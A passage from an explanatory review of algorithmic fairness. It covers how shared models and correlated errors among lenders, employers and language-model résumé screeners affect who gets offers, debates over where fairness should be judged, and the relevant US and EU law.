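### Correcting one lender at a time

Making each lender fairer can create a gap between groups in a market that was fair overall. Suppose two lenders use the same model for group B and reject the same 10% of good borrowers. In group A, each lender rejects 20% of good borrowers, but only 10% are rejected by both and get no offer. A regulator then requires each lender to satisfy equal opportunity, and each complies by approving a random half of the group A applicants it used to reject. No good borrower is worse off, but the share who get no offer is now 2.5% in group A and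 still 10% in group B.

In another of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, equalizing one lender's error rates does more harm. One lender serves only group A and never makes a mistake. The other serves everyone, makes no mistakes in group B, and wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers in group A. At first, every good borrower gets an offer from at least one lender. If the second lender equalizes its error rates by also rejecting 20% of good borrowers in group B, those borrowers get no offer, because the first lender doesn't serve their group.

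The researchers measured how often corrections made outcomes less fair, using data on about 890,000 loans made through the platform Lending Club from 2007 to 2015. The public data don't include race or sex, so they used holding a mortgage as a proxy for membership of a protected group. They trained simple models to predict who would repay, adjusted them to satisfy equal opportunity, and repeated this 500 times for each size of training set. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the adjustment widened the gap in the chance of getting at least one offer.

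| Difference between the two lenders | 300 training loans | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 75–82% | 49–58% | 26–34% |
| Training data | 76–83% | 35–44% | 13–19% |
| Type of model and training data | 74–81% | 36–44% | 14–21% |
| One lender serves only mortgage holders | 52–60% | 5–10% | 0% |

These figures show how often the gap grew but not by how much. In the one run the researchers describe in detail, it grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which would affect very few borrowers. The right-hand column is the most relevant to a large bank, which has plenty of past loans to learn from. The data come from a single platform and cover only people who had already received a loan.

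### When applicants choose where to apply

Applicants usually have some idea which firms are likely to take them. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulate a job market with 50 employers, only some of which follow a fairness rule. In each round, 1,250 new people enter the market, each job seeker applies to one employer, and every employer hires ten people. One group, B, has slightly lower scores on average. Non-complying employers hire the ten highest scorers, while complying employers hire from group B in proportion to its share of the population. After each round, each group shifts its applications towards the kind of employer that accepted more of its applicants from that group.

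When group B is a quarter of the population and 80% of employers comply, the market gets only about half the benefit of full compliance. As group B moves towards the complying employers, other employers receive fewer applications from the group and hire fewer of its members. When group B is half the population, the first 80% of employers to comply make no difference to the overall gap in hiring rates.

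The same sorting can hide which employers comply. The market might settle into a pattern like this:

| | Complying employers | Non-complying employers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 500 | 600 |
| Applicants from group B | 250 | 100 |
| Hired from group A | 75 (15%) | 90 (15%) |
| Hired from group B | 25 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

People keep switching until their group has the same chance of being hired at both kinds of employer. An auditor who compared hiring rates would therefore find that both kinds fail statistical parity by the same amount. Group B's share of recruits does differ, at 25% for complying employers and 10% for the others, but a low share can also mean that few members of the group applied. Dai and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine the hiring policy itself and compare each firm with its competitors.

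Complying employers could instead apply statistical parity to their own applicants. When group B is a quarter of the population, the groups' hiring rates across the whole market become equal once about 30% of employers comply. But workplaces are completely segregated, because group B ends up applying only to the complying employers and the rest hire nobody from it.

Dai and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple and don't offer it as policy advice. Real applicants can apply to many firms at once and often can't tell which ones comply, so sorting is probably weaker in practice.

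### Why firms end up with the same model

In the first lending example, both lenders bought the same model because they lacked data. Firms may also choose the same model because it is more accurate than their own judgement, and still end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies this choice for two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

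Suppose one of three candidates is a star worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth 0. A firm's own judgement ranks the star first 60% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 74% of the time. Otherwise the star is equally likely to come second or last.

| | Firm 1 hires the star | Firm 2 hires the star | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 44% | 44% | 12% |
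| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.5% | 43.5% | 13% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had both relied on their own judgement. Both firms miss the star applicant whenever their shared ranking puts that applicant last, whereas with separate rankings a second firm can correct the first one's mistake.

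Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap, provided the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. A much better algorithm would avoid the trap. For example, if it ranked the star first 80% of the time, the firms would miss the star only 10% of the time, and both would gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

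### The same people rejected everywhere

Shared mistakes are a greater risk to applicants than to firms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. Each company's error rate is 20% whether or not the mistakes overlap. If all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers, but if no candidate is rejected twice, everyone gets at least two.

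Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom every firm fails by the share expected if the firms' mistakes were independent. In the first lending example, the ratio is 1 in group A and 5 in group B. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

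Improving individual products may not help the people for whom every product fails. Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on tasks like recognising spoken commands. When one system improved, only 10% of the errors it corrected were on inputs that the competing systems also got wrong, although 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on such inputs.

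The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The company reuses a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, its software rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If the decisions were independent, at the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would be about 3% and about one person in 6,000.

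Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that study were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to prefer the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different test. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

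When pymetrics ran 939 of these applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the models. But correlated decisions hurt people who can't apply widely. An applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Adding up results across employers can hide unfairness as well as reveal it. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the ratio was significantly below 0.8 for about 11% of individual positions, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

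### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers now also screen applicants with language models, and their decisions may not be independent even when they use different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used the language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job.

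More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so if the pattern has continued, current models' mistakes may be even more similar.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced some of this agreement to post-training, the stage when developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They asked ten openly available models, before and after post-training, to choose between two applicants for the same job. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

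Most of the added agreement seems to concern skills and qualifications, as an employer would want. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. If employers instead had different prejudices, an older applicant would have a chance of finding one who didn't mind their age.

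These results don't test Gradwohl and colleagues' formula, which concerns models that are each fair on their own. The models Bone and colleagues tested were each biased against older applicants, so auditing them separately would have found the problem. To test the formula, researchers would need to compare across groups how often the models wrongly reject the same qualified people.

### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

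Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that repeated rejection doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten are left without one whether or not the employers share a model. When every firm ranks people in the same order, the first firm hires the top-ranked person and the next firm hires the second. Simulations omit this effect when they have each firm interview a fixed share of applicants regardless of what other firms do.

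Kim and colleagues also simulated a market where each firm had one job to fill, and found that a shared model helped applicants in some ways. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, because several firms made offers to the same people, who could then choose. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. That helps people who lack the time or money to apply everywhere. But the firms did worse, because they hired fewer of the strongest candidates than when they used different models.

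Even when the number of jobs is fixed, who misses out can vary. Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms that share a model could make the exclusion of a whole group either more or less likely. If every available model ranked some group at the bottom, a shared model would certainly shut out one group, while a mixture of models might not. If no model were that biased, a shared model could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by bad luck. A person whom every firm ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different favourite.

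The argument from a fixed number of jobs is weaker for credit. A bank with enough money can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so when every bank rejects a good borrower, that doesn't free up a loan for someone else. In the first lending example, the 20% of good borrowers in group B who get no offer lose out, and so do the banks that would have profited from lending to them.

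## Should fairness be judged at the rule or at the market?

When both lenders bought the same model for group B, each satisfied equal opportunity, and a fifth of the good borrowers in that group still got no loan. One could argue that the lenders' rules were fair and the market was not, or that a rule is unfair if it helps produce such a market. The choice affects what an auditor has to measure and who has to make changes.

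### A fair prediction in an unfair setting

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, separates a fair algorithm from its surroundings with an example about coins. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. If each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies, the results could look like this:

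| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads people predicted correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It still violates statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of these measures is necessary for a predictor to be fair. The example does not rule out calibration within groups, because a score of 60% means a 60% chance in either room.

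When a decision based on a fair prediction has an unjust result, the cause may lie in society or in how people use the prediction. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that is hardest on poorer drivers. A city can keep the charge and offset the burden by cutting income tax for low earners. On this view, the firm's prediction in Fish and Stark's pessimistic case that the candidate will accept 0.5 is fair, because the candidate does accept, and the problem lies in the offer and the false beliefs behind it.

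Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, reply that the coin case leaves out what makes real predictions unjust. In that case, nothing is at stake, and no history of injustice connects the rooms to the coins. If people played repeatedly for real benefits, the difference in accuracy would seem less fair, and even less fair if one room stood for a group that society had mistreated. Hedden admits that rooms are unlike race or gender, which influence the features people have. A single fair case is still enough to show that satisfying a measure isn't necessary for fairness, but it doesn't show that unequal error rates are fair in any actual labour market.

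Lazar and Stone still judge the predictor separately. They consider a model unjust if its makers could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Fu and colleagues' best model for Prosper was more accurate for men than for women. By Lazar and Stone's standard, that gap alone would not make the model unjust, but it would be unjust if its makers could cheaply get better data on women. Lazar and Stone hold engineers responsible for making such improvements, but warn them against tuning a model to bring about their own idea of a just society, because doing so could bypass the democratic process.

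### Separate standards for prediction and allocation

In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) divides a decision system into two stages, prediction and allocation. In one example, a bank's model estimates from Alice's income and repayment history that she has a 14.8% chance of defaulting. The bank lends to her because it accepts anyone below 30%. The estimate could be accurate and the 30% limit unjust, or the reverse.

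Two imaginary employers illustrate the difference. One believes that women can't work hard and so underrates a female applicant, but hires her anyway because her record is much stronger than her rival's. The result is fair even though the prediction is biased. The other employer correctly predicts that applicants with a parent at the company will be more productive, because they settle in faster. Few non-Christian applicants have such a parent, since many are children of recent immigrants. These applicants lose out despite being equally talented and diligent, which is unjust if jobs should be awarded for talent and diligence.

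Beigang therefore tests the predictions for bias and then, in an allocation test, asks whether the decisions would track the right properties if the predictions were perfect. This second test can miss a gap between groups that imperfect predictions cause. In Coate and Loury's example, far fewer people had trained in group B than in group A. An employer that hired every trained person and nobody else would pass the allocation test, if training is a legitimate basis for hiring. But if employers could identify trained people perfectly, training would be worth the full value of the job to everyone, and all of group B would train.

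*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz) also separates the two stages, but argues that fairness concerns only the consequences of decisions. In this view, the biased employer's prediction would matter for fairness only through what it led the employer to do.

### What a firm controls and an auditor can check

A firm controls its own rule but not the market. In Coate and Loury's model, no single employer can close the gap in training between groups, so punishing one employer for that gap would be pointless.

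But a firm controls more than its classifier, including where it advertises, what it pays, and whether a rejected person can appeal. The delivery company lost applicants from group B because it put recruits from that group on the night shift, and no change to its test would have brought them back. Penn and Patty likewise treat the consequences of a decision as part of its design. So the argument from control supports judging everything the firm does about hiring, including what falls outside the rule, but not the rest of the market.

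Rules are also easier to audit. Hedden notes that an auditor can check statistical measures from the predictions and the eventual outcomes, without seeing inside the algorithm. Judging an equilibrium also requires a model of how people respond, and different models give different results. Equal hiring rates can backfire in Coate and Loury's model, but they help in Hu and Chen's model of first jobs and in Echenique and Li's model. Whether a wage is blatantly unfair can also depend on which kind of equilibrium an economist considers.

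The contrast is less sharp for equalized odds because firms learn little about the people they reject. Still, two auditors with the same records should agree about a hiring rate, though they could easily disagree about how many people would train under a different rule.

### What the rule leaves out

Programmers often treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit can make technical work on fairness ineffective and sometimes dangerous. They describe five traps:

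- The framing trap is modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Morgan and Pass's manager got recommendations that satisfied equalized odds and then hired only from group A.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit, such as using one employer's screening model on another employer's applicants.
- The formalism trap is expecting a formula to settle what fairness means when people reasonably disagree about it.
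- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes behaviour, as when applicants rewrite their résumés to suit it.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the remedy must be technical. A temporary bonus for workers might do more for group B than a new classifier.

We can't tell from the traps how much context is enough. Fish and Stark's game is also an abstraction, with one job and no history. They had a good reason to include the candidate's beliefs, because this changed the verdict on an offer of 0.5, but a detail that wouldn't change the verdict can be left out.

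*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organisation and the people it judges. In one of the essay's examples, introducing a risk score in Kentucky helped white defendants more than Black defendants. The score was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. But after the score was introduced, leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in more racially mixed urban areas.

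Narayanan also complains that bias audits distract from whether hiring tools work at all. One video-interview product gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could give every group the same average score without giving employers any useful information. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as shop and call-centre work, so the burden falls on poorer people, which an audit of a single tool would not detect.

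However, Narayanan credits campaigners against biased algorithms with some successes. Amazon, for example, scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and it didn't need a theory of the whole labour market to do so.

### Starting from the complaint

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, connect fairness measures to the dispute in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. People who use a fairness measure do the same on a small scale. They assume, for instance, that a just employer would hire equal shares of both groups, and they count any narrowing of the gap as progress. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint, look for its cause, and ask who should correct it.

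Moving towards an ideal in one respect can make things worse. Fazelpour and Lipton take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson: even if a just society would take no notice of race, abolishing race-conscious policies today might not bring that society closer.

The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. Suppose an employer hires 60% of qualified people in group A and 40% in group B. If the gap exists because the test is noisier for group B, the employer needs a better test, but if it exists because a manager overrides the scores, the employer needs to address the overrides. Lowering group B's cut-off might close the gap in either case, but it wouldn't fix the cause.

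Ideal theory also tends to assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires. In Tadjfar and Wang's model, a few discriminatory firms lead all firms to offer women less. A parity rule requires every firm to close its own gap, but it doesn't determine how much of the cost should fall on firms that did not intend to discriminate.

Non-ideal theory is difficult to apply because the causes of a gap are often harder to establish than the gap itself. As Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge, causal fairness measures need a reliable model of how the data arose, and sometimes nobody has one. An auditor may know about a gap for years before anyone can explain it.

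### Smaller gaps and worse outcomes

A firm can narrow the gap between two groups by treating both worse. In the earlier gaming example, raising the cut-off halved the gap in acceptance rates before applicants responded, but the firm accepted far fewer people from both groups.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that a similar problem affects support vector machines, a common type of classifier that draws a dividing line between people to accept and people to reject. They measure each group's welfare by the share of its members the classifier accepts. Unless the fairness constraint is already as strict as possible, some tightening helps neither group, and in some cases both groups lose. Always choosing the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome, society should prefer it too. Chohlas-Wood,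 Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, also argue that popular constraints can leave every group worse off.

Part of Hu and Chen's result comes from how they express the constraint. For mathematical convenience, they limit how closely group membership is related to a person's distance from the classifier's dividing line. These distances can shrink without anyone crossing the line, so the classifier can meet a stricter limit without changing any decision.

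Their argument is a good reason not to rank rules by the size of a gap, but an auditor could find the harm without studying the market, by reporting both acceptance rates as well as the difference between them. Nobody in the model responds to the classifier, and acceptance always counts as a benefit, which isn't true of a loan the borrower can't repay.

### Whose aims the rule serves

Kasy and Abebe (2020) object in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that fairness measures usually take the firm's objective as given. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would satisfy predictive parity, whatever had made some people more productive than others. Kasy and Abebe would instead measure how a rule changes inequality or welfare in the wider population, which requires looking beyond the rule itself.

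Suppose twenty equally qualified people want ten jobs that pay 30. The ten people in group A could earn 25 elsewhere, and the ten in group B could earn only 10.

| | Employer hires 5 from A, 5 from B | Employer hires 2 from A, 8 from B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income in group A | 27.5 | 26 |
| Average income in group B | 20 | 26 |
| Total income of all twenty | 475 | 520 |
| People earning 10 | 5 | 2 |

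Hiring five from each group satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity. Hiring eight from group B violates both, but it equalizes average incomes and raises the total. The equal averages don't show that two members of group B still earn 10. Kasy and Abebe likewise criticize group measures because they can miss large inequalities within a group.

A rejected applicant from group A could reasonably object to being turned down to make up for low wages at other firms. The employer would also need to know what everyone could earn elsewhere. As with Hedden's congestion charge, the government could leave the hiring rule alone and redistribute income through taxes. That answer is less convincing where the government does not intend to redistribute.

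Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose a rule's objective. One way to study this is to infer from decisions how much weight they give each person's welfare. Suppose a lender gives its last loan to someone who would gain 1 from it and refuses someone who would gain 4. It acts as if the refused person's welfare counted for at most a quarter as much as the borrower's. People the lender refused can then dispute that specific weight, although the weight doesn't show that the lender is wrong. Hu and Chen use a similar calculation.

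### Rule tests as warning signs

Hedden and Narayanan disagree about where to judge fairness, but they largely agree about how to use statistical measures of it. Hedden accepts that violating a statistical measure may be some evidence of unfairness. Narayanan calls these measures "at best diagnostics" and says nobody should treat them as constraints. Jung and colleagues made a similar suggestion about equalized odds.

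On this view, a violation should start an investigation. If a lender approves 80% of good borrowers in group A and 60% in group B, the investigator might check whether the lender's data on group B are poorer, whether staff override the model, and whether rejected applicants find loans elsewhere. The coin case shows that a violation can be a false alarm. Fish and Stark's example of a firm that pays everyone equally badly shows that a serious problem may produce no violation, so passing the test should not end an inquiry that began for another reason.

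The main weakness of this approach is enforcement. A firm can always offer an explanation for a gap, and New York's audit law lets employers keep using a tool whatever ratio they publish. A warning has force only if the firm must then justify the gap or remove it. A regulator would also need other ways to detect harm, such as complaints from applicants and surveys of pay.

### The data a market test needs

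*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, a paper on fairness measures, considers structural injustice only as far as a decision system's own data can reveal it. A test of the market would need information that most firms never collect:

| Missing information | Possible source | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| People who never applied | surveys of qualified people, records of who saw an advertisement | whether a firm's conduct keeps a group away |
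| Offers that people refused | offers linked to later earnings | whether a low offer led to a low wage |
| Results at other firms | vendors' records, or several firms' models run on the same applicants | whether the same people fail everywhere |
| Costs of applying | surveys of time and money spent | whether qualified people in one group pay more to get through |

Some companies already have some of this data. Hired.com had data on offers, and pymetrics had results across employers. Costs are harder to observe, and Milli and colleagues had to assume them.

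American lenders face a further obstacle because federal rules generally stop them from asking applicants about race or sex, except in mortgage lending. Linking records across firms would also create a privacy risk, which a regulator could reduce by following a sample of volunteers.

To call an outcome blatantly unfair, an investigator has to compare it with another equilibrium, which even complete records of the existing market would not describe. The data can show that a group earns less or gets fewer loans, but the claim that both sides could do better depends on a model.

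### Where the law looks

American employment law already requires employers to justify some gaps between groups. Patty and Penn distinguish disparate treatment, such as hiring on the basis of sex, from disparate impact, where one group does worse than another whether or not anyone intended it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, once a claimant identifies the practice that causes a gap, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

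Courts usually apply this test to a single step in one employer's process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a promotion exam. The employer eventually promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this result did not excuse the exam.

Courts can also consider people who never applied. Alabama set a minimum height and weight for prison guards that excluded about 41% of American women and under 1% of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted these national figures because people who knew they would not meet the minimums might not have applied.

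An employer can't always respond to a gap by throwing out the test. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the city had acted illegally. Patty and Penn use the case to show how the two doctrines can conflict.

Federal enforcement has weakened since then. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later told staff to close its pending ones. Title VII still allows rejected applicants to sue. Borrowers have less protection, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't expressly mention disparate impact. The act's regulation recognized such claims, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to end that recognition.

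The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must check their data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, document how the systems work and make them suitably accurate. Deployers, such as employers and banks, must monitor the system, tell applicants they are using it and assign competent people to oversee it. Banks must also assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights, a duty that doesn't apply to most private employers. The act doesn't set a minimum hiring rate or limit differences in error rates.

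Two of the act's provisions cover more than the individual decision. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased results will influence later data. Providers must also monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This probably would not oblige anyone to count the good borrowers whom every bank refuses. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

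### Who should put it right

Enforcing these laws mostly means finding a particular employer, lender or provider that broke a rule. That is difficult when two lenders each satisfy equal opportunity and the gap comes from their shared model. The company that sold them the model may be better able to notice the problem, because it can compare results across its customers.

A lawsuit in California is testing how far such a company's legal responsibility extends. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after more than 100 rejections. In 2024 a federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

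Anderson, whom Fazelpour and Lipton quote, would ask who can change the mechanism that causes the injustice, as well as who is to blame for it. A firm that shares a candidate's mistake about the market may deserve no blame, but a government or recruitment platform could still publish what similar jobs pay.

If fairness is judged at the market, firms may use their shared responsibility as an excuse to wait for one another to act. It makes more sense to hold each firm accountable for its own rule and the conditions around it, and to have a public body check the rules' combined effects. In the shared lending model example, that body could run both lenders' models on the same applicants and arrange for one lender to use a different model for group B. If the two models' mistakes were independent, good borrowers in group B would then be as likely as those in group A to get at least one offer.
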